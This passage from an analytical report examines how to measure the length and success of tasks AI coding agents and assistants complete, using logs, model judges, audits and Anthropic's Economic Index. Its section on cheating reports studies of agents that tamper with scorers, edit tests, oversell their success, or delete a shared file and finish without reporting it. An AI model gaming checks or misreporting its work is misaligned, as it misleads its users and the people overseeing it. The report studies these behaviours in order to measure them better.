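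A merge doesn't prove that a second person examined the code either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* tracks merged agent pull requests in projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars on GitHub. In May and early June 2026, 44.3% of them had no human reviewer, and from mid-July to mid-August, 54.5% had none. The samples contain only 230 and 268 pull requests, and a pull request's author doesn't count as a reviewer, even if they carefully read their agent's code before merging it.

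A person may also have written some of the merged code. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) audited 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributes to agents. In 22% of them, both the agent and a person had made substantive changes, and in another 6% only a person had. Counting every merge as the agent's success would therefore overstate what it can do alone.

A longer-term test of success is whether the code is still in place months later. The analytics firm GitClear had earlier found that developers were reverting or updating a growing share of lines within two weeks, which raised fears that AI-written code wouldn't last. But GitClear could not identify which lines came from AI. Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests for at least five months and found that agent code did not change sooner than human code in the same projects.

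But survival is an imperfect measure of quality. Developers change good code to add features, and bug fixes accounted for only 36% of the commits that changed agent code, close to the 33% for human code. Bad code can survive because nobody uses it. A file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether someone would change the agent's code than the code itself was, so survival partly measures how actively developers work on that part of the project.

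The result also depends on the analysis. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated the comparison in 88 ways. In nearly every version, code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code. Code from Devin, which works more autonomously, changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the analysis treated every line as independent. The number fell to 3 when the analysis allowed for similarities between lines in the same project, which the same commits often change together. Xia and Miller had earlier found that agent code received bug fixes at about 1.5 times the rate of human code. When Rahman and colleagues applied that study's design to their own data, the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each change.

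### Judged and verified success

Anthropic's study of Claude Code combines a model judge with several of these signs. The judge reads the transcript and decides whether the user succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions without a clear goal. A second classifier looks for evidence of success, such as matching commits, passing tests or the user's explicit approval. A session counts as a verified success only if the judge rated it successful and it contains at least one hard sign of success.

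| User's apparent expertise in the task | Verified success | At least partial success, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The two measures differ so much partly because the looser one includes partial success. If the invoice repair worked for domestic customers but not foreign ones, the judge could count it as a partial success but not as a verified success. Even a complete repair doesn't count as verified if nobody tests it, commits it or confirms that it works.

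About 27% of sessions involved planning, exploring existing software, analysing data or writing prose, which seldom produce hard evidence of success. These tasks explain only a little of the gap between verified success and the looser measure. Among people in software occupations, the verified success rate was about 30% across all sessions and 34% in sessions that changed code, where the looser measure was 89%. Most of the gap must therefore come from partial successes and from coding sessions that ended without hard evidence.

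The rate of complete success probably lies between the two measures, but neither is a strict limit, since tests can pass on faulty code and the judge can reject good work. This range is too wide for estimating a time horizon, because a 30% success rate would put the typical task beyond the agents' 50% horizon, while a 90% rate would put it well within that horizon.

Some of the gap in verified success between novices and more expert users may reflect how much evidence of success their sessions contain. The classifier rates expertise partly on what users ask Claude to verify, so a user who asks for a full test run looks more expert and also creates the evidence that verified success requires. Anthropic compared sessions matched on type of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupation group, but this doesn't remove the problem. On the looser measure of success, the gap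 is much smaller in relative terms, with rates of 91–92% for more expert users and 77% for novices.

### How judge errors can hide a decline

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it rates as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it rates as failures. Together they determine the success rate that an analyst sees:

observed success = sensitivity × true success + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true success)

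Suppose a judge has 95% sensitivity on all tasks, but 70% specificity on short tasks and 50% on long ones. These figures are invented. The table shows what happens if the agent really succeeds on half the short tasks and 30% of the long ones.

| Per 100 sessions | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 30 |
| Real successes that the judge accepts | 47.5 | 28.5 |
| Failures that the judge accepts | 15 | 35 |
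| Observed successes | 62.5 | 63.5 |

The true rate falls by 20 points, while the observed rate rises by one. If users gave an agent longer tasks every month, the observed rate on the company's chart could stay flat even as the true rate fell steeply.

The effect on a time horizon is even worse. With a specificity of 50%, the judge accepts half of all failures, so an agent that failed every task would appear to succeed half the time. An agent's observed success rate could never fall below 50%, so its time horizon would seem unlimited.

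An analyst who knows the judge's accuracy can reverse the calculation:

true success = (observed success + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the short tasks, the correction changes the measured success rate of 62.5% to the true rate of 50%. If the analyst also uses the short-task specificity of 70% for the long tasks, the corrected rate is about 52%, but the true rate is 30%. The correction therefore needs reliable accuracy figures for tasks of the same length.

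Those figures are also uncertain, because specificity can be estimated only from failed sessions. If people check 50 failed short tasks and the judge has rejected 35 of them, the estimated specificity is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. With that uncertainty alone, the corrected success rate could be anywhere from 38% to 58%.

### Agents that cheat or misreport their work

An agent can produce convincing signs of success without doing the work. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to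 free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Small differences between models mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

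These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan designed to reveal cheating, and many real tasks offer no obvious shortcut, so they aren't the shares of real sessions that involve cheating. But a long session can offer several shortcuts. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such opportunities many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent cheated at 4.1% of its opportunities and a long session contained 20 independent ones, it would cheat at least once in 57% of those sessions. At a rate of 0.8%, it would do so in 15%.

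Undetected cheating can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model completes 60% of its tasks honestly and cheats on 1%, while another completes 50% honestly and cheats on 20%. A judge that recognises ordinary failures but counts every cheat as a success would report success rates of 61% and 70%, making the second model appear better.

There is less evidence from real use. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping limits and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of incidents, including 45 of test tampering. These two collections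 show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions the incidents came from.

Model judges can catch some of this. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files. A model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Longer and harder tasks are likely to be more difficult to judge. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* shows that models that almost never cheat on standard tasks do so more often on harder variants. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the agent explicitly justified its actions in its written reasoning. A judge that saw only the commands and the final report would miss that justification.

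A judge from the same model family as the agent may share its blind spots. Anthropic's classifiers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the work of other Claude models. If the judge and the agent misunderstand the same tax rule, the judge will accept an incorrect fix. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, but both models could be wrong. METR's transcript study instead used OpenAI's models to judge Claude Code sessions.

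A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges each accept 30% of failed sessions, and a session counts as successful only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of failures will get through. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 30%.

### Random audits, later checks and questions to users

The most direct remedy is for people to check a random sample of sessions, including ones the judge did not flag. NIST, the US standards agency, had people review every case of successful cheating that its transcript-reading tool flagged in agent evaluations. This removed false alarms, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed other cases. To find out how many, people would have to check sessions the tool did not flag.

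Suppose the judge from the earlier example accepts 625 of 1,000 short sessions. Auditors examine 100 of the accepted sessions and find that 76 really succeeded. They also examine 100 of the rejected ones and find 7 successes. The estimated success rate is

0.625 × 76% + 0.375 × 7% ≈ 50%

The margin of error is about 5.5 points. Without the judge, the auditors would need about 310 verdicts to reach the same margin, so in this example the judge saves only about a third of the human work.

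Auditors should run the software and test it on difficult cases, because a faulty repair can look correct in a transcript. That requires access to private code, which the privacy systems described earlier are designed to prevent. A company could ask users for permission or study its own staff, but people who agree to an audit may not be typical users.

Later checks can find faults that nobody could see when the session ended. Cursor calculates a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that remains in the user's files after fixed intervals. Heule and Katz treat a low rate as a sign that users had to correct the agent's first attempt. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues found that half of the lines that later commits changed or deleted had lasted about 40 days or more, so a two-week check would miss most of the changes. Comparing the agent's code with human code in the same project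 and recording whether each change fixed a fault would both help to separate poor work from ordinary maintenance. Developers may have moved to a newer model by the time the result is available.

Companies could also ask a random sample of users what happened. This would cover work that leaves no code, such as research or planning, but many users won't answer. Suppose a company asks 1,000 people, and 160 of the 200 who reply report success. That is 80% of those who replied, but the rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 16% to 96%, depending on the other 800. The company could narrow this range by choosing some of the non-responders at random and paying them to answer.

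Users may also not notice a fault, especially if they used the agent because they lacked the expertise to do the work themselves. Asking them specific questions a few weeks later would help. The web shop's developer could probably say whether anyone had needed to correct an invoice since the repair, even without knowing whether the new tax code was right.

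## What do economic usage indices show about the length of tasks AI completes?

Economic usage indices cover many more kinds of work than coding agent logs. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in early 2025, estimates how long each task would take a person and whether the AI succeeded. In January 2026, Anthropic combined these two estimates into something like a time horizon, though it doesn't mean the same thing as METR's. This horizon was 3.5 hours for API requests and about 19 hours for conversations on Claude.ai.

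### How the index scores a conversation

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed one million Claude.ai conversations and one million API records from a week in November 2025. A Claude model matched each one to a task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. More than 3,000 O*NET tasks appeared in the Claude.ai sample. The most common, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of conversations.

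An O*NET task can be almost any length. Correcting software errors, for example, could mean changing one line or reworking a whole program. Claude therefore also scored each conversation on nine attributes, which Anthropic calls "primitives".

Suppose the web shop's developer had pasted the tax code into Claude.ai instead of using a coding agent. Claude finds a wrong rule for foreign customers and suggests a correction, but the corrected code produces an error. The developer pastes in the error message, Claude revises the code, and the developer replies that it works. The table gives invented scores for this conversation beside the averages that Appel and colleagues report.

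| Attribute | This conversation | Software requests | All Claude.ai conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time without AI | 2 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Time the user spent with Claude | 15 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 15.4 minutes |
| Contains several tasks | No | 8% | 9% |
| User could have done it alone | Yes | 82% | 88% |
| Education needed to understand the prompt | 14 years | 13.8 years | 12.2 years |
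| Education needed to understand the response | 14 years | 13.8 years | 12.2 years |
| Done for work | Yes | 64% | 46% |
| Claude's autonomy, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Success | Yes | 61% | 67% |

Autonomy here means how much Claude decides for itself. A request to translate a paragraph scores low even if the user leaves all the work to Claude, because there is little to decide.

The conversation would then be grouped with about 60,000 others under the O*NET task for correcting software errors. Anthropic's horizon estimate uses the combined figures for each O*NET task, so it would not show the developer's two-hour success separately.

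Appel and colleagues checked the Claude.ai scores against a researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations on which users had left feedback. For the API scores, they used internal and artificial data. Scores from a simple question about success agreed better with human ratings than scores from a more elaborate one. They describe the scores as "directionally accurate", which is enough to tell whether one kind of work succeeds more often than another. Estimating a horizon requires more precision, because it depends on the exact task length at which the success rate crosses 50%.

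The index's question about human time, taken with minimal changes from Tamkin and McCrory, refers to "the tasks done by the Assistant" rather than what the user requested. If Claude fails a 40-hour request and produces only a two-hour fragment, the index can therefore record a failure on a two-hour task. If this happens often, the index makes short tasks look harder than they are and leaves out many failures on long ones.

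### The January estimate

Anthropic plotted the success rate of each O*NET task against the time it takes a human, leaving out tasks with fewer than 100 conversations, and fitted a straight line for each platform. On the API, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. It fell much more slowly on Claude.ai, where Anthropic had to extend the line to find where it would reach 50%.

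| Source | What each data point represents | Help from a person | Fitted curve | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | One O*NET task, averaged over single responses | None within the record | Straight line | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | One O*NET task, averaged over conversations | User can correct Claude | Straight line, extrapolated | About 19 hours |
| METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One built task | None | Logistic curve | About 2 hours |
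| METR, Claude Opus 4.5 | One built task | None | Logistic curve | About 5 hours |

The usage data predates Opus 4.5. The usage figures come from more than one model, and every other column of the table differs too, so the table doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 did better in real use than in METR's tests.

### What a single response leaves out

METR grades an agent only after it has had the chance to find and fix its errors. But the index counts a failed step as a failure even if the agent later fixes it, because each API record holds a single response.

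Splitting agents' work into separate records also distorts task length. By February 2026, Claude Code accounted for a large share of the sampled API traffic. Anthropic noted that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller requests, which the index labels as separate tasks. A model that got better at long projects could therefore make the tasks in the API data look shorter.

Claude.ai conversations are complete, but the user contributes to the work. Someone may ask for a business plan, reject the market analysis, supply better figures and then request a new budget. If the finished plan would take a person ten hours to produce, the index can record a ten-hour success even though Claude never did more than an hour's worth of that work at a time.

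### Averages and straight lines

Averaging results by O*NET task can hide the effect of length. Suppose Claude succeeds on 80% of one-hour debugging jobs and 40% of three-hour ones, and on 80% of four-hour business plans and 40% of eight-hour ones. With equal numbers of shorter and longer jobs, debugging averages two hours and 60% success, and business plans average six hours and 60% success. A line through these averages is flat and never reaches 50%, even though doubling the length of a business plan halves the chance of success. A similar effect may partly explain why the Claude.ai line falls so slowly.

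The estimated 50% time horizon also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. Anthropic's description of the API data is consistent with a success rate of 60% at half an hour and 45% at five hours. A straight line through those points crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, while METR's logistic curve through the same points would cross at about 2.3 hours, which shortens the estimated horizon by a third.

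That logistic curve would also give the API an 80% horizon of less than a minute, compared with METR's 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. Such a short horizon is implausible as a limit on the model. It arises because about 40% of API responses fail even on tasks of less than an hour, and length can't be the main reason for those failures. Some requests probably lacked information, some were unfinished steps in a longer job, and the judge may have got some wrong. All of these lower the measured success rate at every task length, which shortens the horizon whether or not the model struggles with long tasks.

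The estimated horizon also depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. Across all API records, Appel and colleagues report an average human time of 1.7 hours and a success rate of 49%. A straight line fitted to individual records would pass through that point, so if success falls with length, it would cross 50% before 1.7 hours. Anthropic's line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, more than twice as long, probably because its chart counts a rare O*NET task as much as a common one. Weighting tasks equally and weighting them by frequency are both defensible.

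The 19-hour figure is even less reliable. The average Claude.ai conversation has a human time of 3.1 hours and a 67% success rate, and a straight line from there to 50% at 19 hours falls by only about one percentage point per hour. If the judge's success rates were five points too high at every length, correcting them would reduce the 19-hour figure to about 14 hours and the API figure from 3.5 hours to 2. There is also no reason to expect the trend to stay linear so far beyond the typical conversation.

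### Different users and different models

METR gives every model the same tasks, while users choose what to bring to Claude. Anthropic points out that users choose based on what they expect to work, how much effort the task takes to explain and how much time they might save. If people avoid requests they expect to fail, the observed success rate will be higher than the rate for tasks in general. Companies that use the API also tend to pick work that suits automation, while Claude.ai users can pick work that benefits from discussion, so comparing the two platforms isn't a fair test of whether conversation helps.

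Users also choose which model to use, and in February 2026 they were more likely to select Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for tasks from better-paid occupations. Anthropic found that the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API for every additional $10 in hourly wage. These tasks also tend to be longer. Tamkin and McCrory found a correlation of 0.8 between the average wage of an occupational group and the estimated length of the tasks people brought to Claude.

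If users made similar choices in November, stronger models handled a larger share of the long tasks than of the short ones. That would make the line flatter than it would be for a single model. The effect is probably modest, since a $40 difference in wages corresponds to only 6 points on Claude.ai and about 11 on the API.

### What an "effective" horizon is good for

Anthropic recognises most of these differences. It describes its result as an "effective" task horizon, which reflects the model and its users together and isn't limited to coding. Anthropic sees METR's tests as measuring the limit of what models can do autonomously.

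The same model can complete much longer jobs when a user checks its work. Suppose a job consists of steps that would each take a person half an hour, and Claude gets each one right 90% of the time. Working alone, it has about a 50% chance of completing six or seven steps, or a little over three hours of work. Now suppose the user checks every step and has Claude retry each wrong one once. If the retry is also right 90% of the time, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and Claude has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, or 34 hours of work.

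This example is optimistic because it assumes that the user notices every mistake and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Real users miss some errors, and a model that misunderstands a task may repeat the same mistake. But even a less attentive user's checking and retrying could explain a gap as large as the one between 3.5 and 19 hours.

An effective horizon is useful to an employer who wants to know what staff can accomplish with Claude, since they will be there to correct it. It is also a reasonable input for economic estimates, where it makes sense to use the tasks that people choose and the help they give. Anthropic had calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. When it reduced the time saved on each task in line with the success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points using Claude.ai data and 1.0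 using API data.

The effective horizon is much less useful for deciding whether an agent could run a two-day project unattended. It could rise because of a better model, more careful users or easier requests, and the March 2026 edition found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often. The measure can also stay level while models improve because, as Anthropic notes, users may bring harder versions of the same O*NET task to a better model.

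### Changes after January

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the estimated human time per conversation on Claude.ai fell by about two minutes, even though the models improved. Over the same months, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, whose horizon in METR's tests was more than twice that of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic attributes the simpler mix of tasks partly to new, more casual users and partly to coding work moving to the API. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total. The fall therefore reflects changes in who used Claude.ai and for what, and is not evidence that the models had stopped improving.

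Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions avoids some of these problems because it uses whole sessions and compares similar kinds of work. It measures the size of a task by its estimated price on a freelance marketplace. From October 2025 to April 2026, the average price rose by 27%. It rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so the overall rise wasn't simply a shift towards more expensive categories. Success rates in sessions that produced code also rose.

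Tasks became more valuable and the agent succeeded more often. Together, these trends are better evidence of improvement than either alone, because an unchanged agent given more demanding work would probably have succeeded less often. The prices still can't be converted into hours, since a short job for a specialist may cost as much as a long routine one. Anthropic treats the prices as coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time.

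The June 2026 edition of the index replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and began to record what each conversation produced, such as a report, an explanation or an app. Its main text contains no new task horizon, but it shows how strongly the product affects the way people work with a model. On the five-point scale, Anthropic found that autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, the company's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more in Claude Code for the same kind of output.

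For blog posts, for example, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude Code users chose Opus more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet. An effective horizon from chat therefore may not apply to a coding agent, even if both run the same model.

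### Asking users what AI can do

The June edition also linked usage records to a survey that Anthropic had launched in April. For each respondent, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions from mid-May to early June. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, leaving about 9,700 people. Anthropic matched the survey responses to the usage records inside its privacy system.

Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, both at the time of the survey and 12 months later, choosing from five bands between "almost none" and "nearly all". Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for the later date, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates for the present about 10 percentage points lower than those of people in their first year of work.

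People who delegated more of their sessions to Claude also thought AI could do more of their work. Anthropic says that delegating whole tasks may teach people what AI can do, or that people who already think AI is capable may delegate more. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but Anthropic could survey the same people again and check whether their estimates rose after they began to delegate more.

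The survey doesn't give a time horizon either, because it asked respondents what share of their tasks AI can do, not how long those tasks take. A support worker who answers 60 short enquiries a day could truthfully say that AI can do nearly all of them, even if it couldn't complete a two-hour task. Respondents also weren't typical of US workers, since about 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment. The survey also excluded infrequent users.

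The June questions were about work in general, so the answers can't be used to check how Claude scored any one conversation. Anthropic could use the same link between surveys and sessions to ask about particular sessions.

### Later and comparable studies

In November 2026, the index's public page still listed June 26 as the date of Anthropic's last update. Anthropic has since applied its methods to research work. *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examines 207,000 research sessions to find out how scientists use Claude and why they use it more for some tasks than others.

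OpenAI's closest counterpart is the Codex study by Johnston and colleagues, which estimates the length of requests but not whether the agent completed them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) provides a weak indicator of ChatGPT's success. It analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, who asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. For the same scientific task, they did so more often when the request needed greater expertise. This could be because ChatGPT made more mistakes on difficult requests or because the scientists checked those answers more carefully.

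## Which tasks do people hand to agents, and how does that distort the evidence?

Users choose which tasks to delegate to an AI system before anything is logged, so a logged success rate covers only the tasks that someone thought worth delegating.

### When delegating is worth the trouble

A user who delegates has to explain the task, wait for the result and check it. If the agent fails, the user still has to do the work by hand. Let H be the time the task takes by hand, K the time the user spends explaining, waiting and checking, and p the agent's chance of success. Delegating takes K + (1 − p) × H on average, so it saves time when

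p > K ÷ H

Suppose the invoice repair would take the developer three hours by hand, while explaining it, waiting and checking the result would take 45 minutes. Delegating is worthwhile if the agent's chance of success is above 25%. Renaming a setting takes five minutes by hand and perhaps four to describe and check, so the agent's chance of success has to be above 80%. The threshold is also 80% for a three-hour contract review if the lawyer needs 2 hours and 24 minutes to explain it and check the agent's reading.

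These thresholds distort success rates. Suppose the agent's chances of success range evenly from 0 to 100% within each kind of task, so that it would succeed on half the tasks of each kind if users delegated them all. If users judge those chances correctly, the agent will succeed on 90% of the renames they delegate but about 63% of the invoice repairs. Success would then appear to fall as tasks get longer, even though the agent is equally good at both kinds. This could explain some of the decline in success with task length in Anthropic's Economic Index.

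The observed success rate can also fall because delegating gets easier. A developer who does other work while the agent runs loses no time waiting. If delegating an invoice repair then takes 18 minutes of the developer's time instead of 45, the threshold for delegating drops to 10% and the observed success rate drops to 55%, even though the model hasn't changed.

This simple rule leaves out mistakes that the user doesn't notice. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes them in a model where a worker chooses whether to delegate and how carefully to check. In its illustrative figures, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and a success is worth 14 units more to the worker than a failure. Delegating without checking therefore loses the worker an average of 1.4 units, but the worker still comes out ahead if doing the task by hand would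 take more than 1.4 units of effort. A rational worker may thus delegate a task that the AI does worse, so a rise in delegation doesn't show that agents have become better than their users at the work.

In this model, the worker's gain is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so for tasks of the same kind it is best to delegate either all or none. Huang and colleagues show that a tiny change in the AI's ability, or in the worker's ability to catch its errors, can flip that choice.

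Delegation has also risen suddenly inside OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues found that in departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI output rose gradually to about 20% by early April 2026, then jumped to about 75% within a month. The tools were improving and the company was running training sessions at the time. It is much more likely that these changes made delegation worthwhile for many tasks at once than that the models became nearly four times as capable in a month.

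### An improvement that the success rate doesn't show

Suppose a team has 40 long tasks and a model could do 12 of them (30%). The team delegates the ten most promising, and the model completes six (60%). A new model could do 20 of the 40 (50%). The team trusts it with 30 tasks, and it completes 18 (again 60%).

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model could do | 12 of 40 (30%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
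| Tasks delegated | 10 | 30 |
| Delegated tasks completed | 6 (60%) | 18 (60%) |
| Tasks it could have done but never received | 6 | 2 |

The success rate in the logs is 60% both times. The improvement appears only as a rise in the number of tasks delegated, and an analyst can't tell from that rise whether the model improved or the team became more willing to take risks.

The analyst can still work out the limits of what the logs allow. Let d be the share of all tasks that users delegate, s the success rate on those tasks, and u the success rate the model would have had on the rest. Then

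overall success = d × s + (1 − d) × u

The logs contain no information about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Overall success therefore lies between d × s and d × s + (1 − d). For the old model, d is 0.25 and s is 0.6, so the bounds are 15% and 90%. For the new model, d is 0.75 and s is still 0.6, so the bounds are 45% and 70%. The new range lies entirely inside the old one, so the bounds don't prove that the model improved.

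Delegating more tasks wouldn't solve this problem, because the observed success rate always lies within the range between the lower and upper bounds. If that rate stays at 60% for both models, their ranges will always overlap.

The range narrows if we assume that people delegate the tasks the model is most likely to complete. The model should then do no better on the tasks they keep than on the ones they delegate, so the upper bound falls to 60% for both models. The range becomes 15–60% for the old model and 45–60% for the new one. This assumption fails if a team keeps easy tasks for reasons such as confidentiality.

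The worst-case bounds are always 1 − d apart, and d is small in most workplaces. Johnston and colleagues found that, over 28 days, 17.3% of people who used ChatGPT or Codex through an organisation's account used Codex at least once. Even if everyone had the same number of tasks and those people gave Codex all of theirs, the bounds would be 83 percentage points apart. Fewer than 1% of people with individual accounts used Codex.

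### Avoided failures and untried abilities

Users avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail at, which inflates the logged success rate, as Anthropic noted of its own index. But users also hold back work that an agent could do. Some have never tried an agent, or prefer to do important work themselves. Others can't afford the computing, or work for a company that doesn't let agents see its customer records.

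Which tasks people hand to agents appears to depend a great deal on habit. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. The other 80% probably have data analyses that an agent could do, and none of this work appears in a coding agent's logs.

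It is less clear whether people avoid giving agents high-stakes tasks. Earlier research suggested that people mostly delegate tasks with little at stake. But the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, one of the outside groups that studied Claude usage in spring 2026, found that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic reports that these tasks were most common when people sought professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. This is evidence that people seek AI help with important work, but it doesn't show that they leave an agent to do that work alone.

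Users' estimates also suggest that some of AI's abilities go unused. In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, survey respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic had observed Claude doing in their occupations. Unused ability could explain this gap, but Anthropic suggests that it may also arise because not everyone does every task in their occupation and because the survey overrepresented heavier AI users.

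The two distortions matter most for the longest tasks. If users believe that an agent can't manage a 200-hour project, they won't try one, and the logs will contain no evidence that they are wrong. Projects that an agent could manage but users don't try would make up part of the deployment overhang that Anthropic describes. Any enthusiasts who do try a 200-hour project will probably choose one that suits an agent unusually well, such as translating a program with thousands of existing tests into another programming language. A high success rate on those projects wouldn't carry over to other 200-hour work.

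### Who is in the data

Early users of a new tool are rarely typical. In the survey of social scientists, Anthropic found that researchers with typically male names used coding agents at twice the rate of those with typically female names, and that researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use them than others. Women made up 12% of the people whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their Claude sessions, and their use of Claude was 7.3 percentage points less automated than men's after accounting for occupation. If the user base became more balanced, average delegation could fall even as the models improved.

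The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index shows how quickly the mix of tasks can change. Between a week in November and a week in February, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. The average US hourly wage for the kinds of work done on Claude.ai also fell, from $49.30 to $47.90, because requests became more casual and coding moved to the API, where the average rose.

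Such shifts can change the overall success rate. In the November data, Anthropic rated 78% of requests for help with personal life as successful, compared with 61% of software requests. If 10% of all conversations switched from software to personal life, the overall rate would rise by 1.7 percentage points even if the model stayed the same.

The March edition also compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The earlier users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026), they were also 8.7 points less likely to just hand over an instruction, and more likely to refine the result over several rounds.

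Their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people only within the same narrow task, such as financial analysis of specific companies. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work. The type of task therefore explains only part of the gap.

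Anthropic suggests that people get better at using Claude with practice, but acknowledges that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start and that dissatisfied users may have left. Departures alone could explain the whole gap in success rates between new and experienced users. Suppose half of all new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group gives up within six months, the average among those who remain is 73%. The experienced users' success rate would be 3 points higher even though nobody had learned anything.

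Comparisons between countries have the same problem. In the November data, Anthropic found that users in countries with more Claude use per person gave it shorter tasks and less autonomy, probably because technical early adopters still account for much of the use in countries where few people have adopted it. Success was lower in countries whose users wrote more sophisticated prompts, possibly because those users attempted harder tasks. Among US states, success was higher where prompts were more sophisticated, but that relationship disappeared once Anthropic accounted for other differences. Either comparison alone could easily mislead an analyst about what makes Claude succeed.

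The mix of tasks can also change within a single product. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while data analysis and writing documents together roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic doesn't know whether people had fewer faults to fix, dealt with them during other work or found new uses for the agent. An overall success rate for April therefore covers a different mix of tasks from October's.

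### What counts as one observation

The result depends on whether an analyst samples actions, sessions or users. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Sampling tool calls, like sampling API requests, gives more weight to long runs, and Anthropic warns that this overrepresents software projects in which an agent edits files repeatedly.

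Software's share of tool calls could be much larger than its share of runs. Suppose the average software run has 20 tool calls and the average run in other fields has five. If software makes up half of all tool calls, it makes up only 20% of runs, because 20 software runs and 80 other runs each produce 400 calls in total. If software runs averaged 80 calls and still made up half of all calls, they would be about 6% of runs. Weighting each sampled call by one divided by the number of calls in its run would correct for this, but Anthropic has no reliable count of calls per run for other companies' agents.

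Averages over users can also differ greatly from averages over output. Among engineers with organisational accounts, Johnston and colleagues found that Codex produced an average of 26.8% of each person's combined ChatGPT and Codex output but 88.3% of the group's total, because a minority used Codex very heavily. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. The per-person average weights everyone equally, so it is the better guide to how common agent use is. The share of total output is better for measuring how much work agents do, but it mostly describes heavy users.

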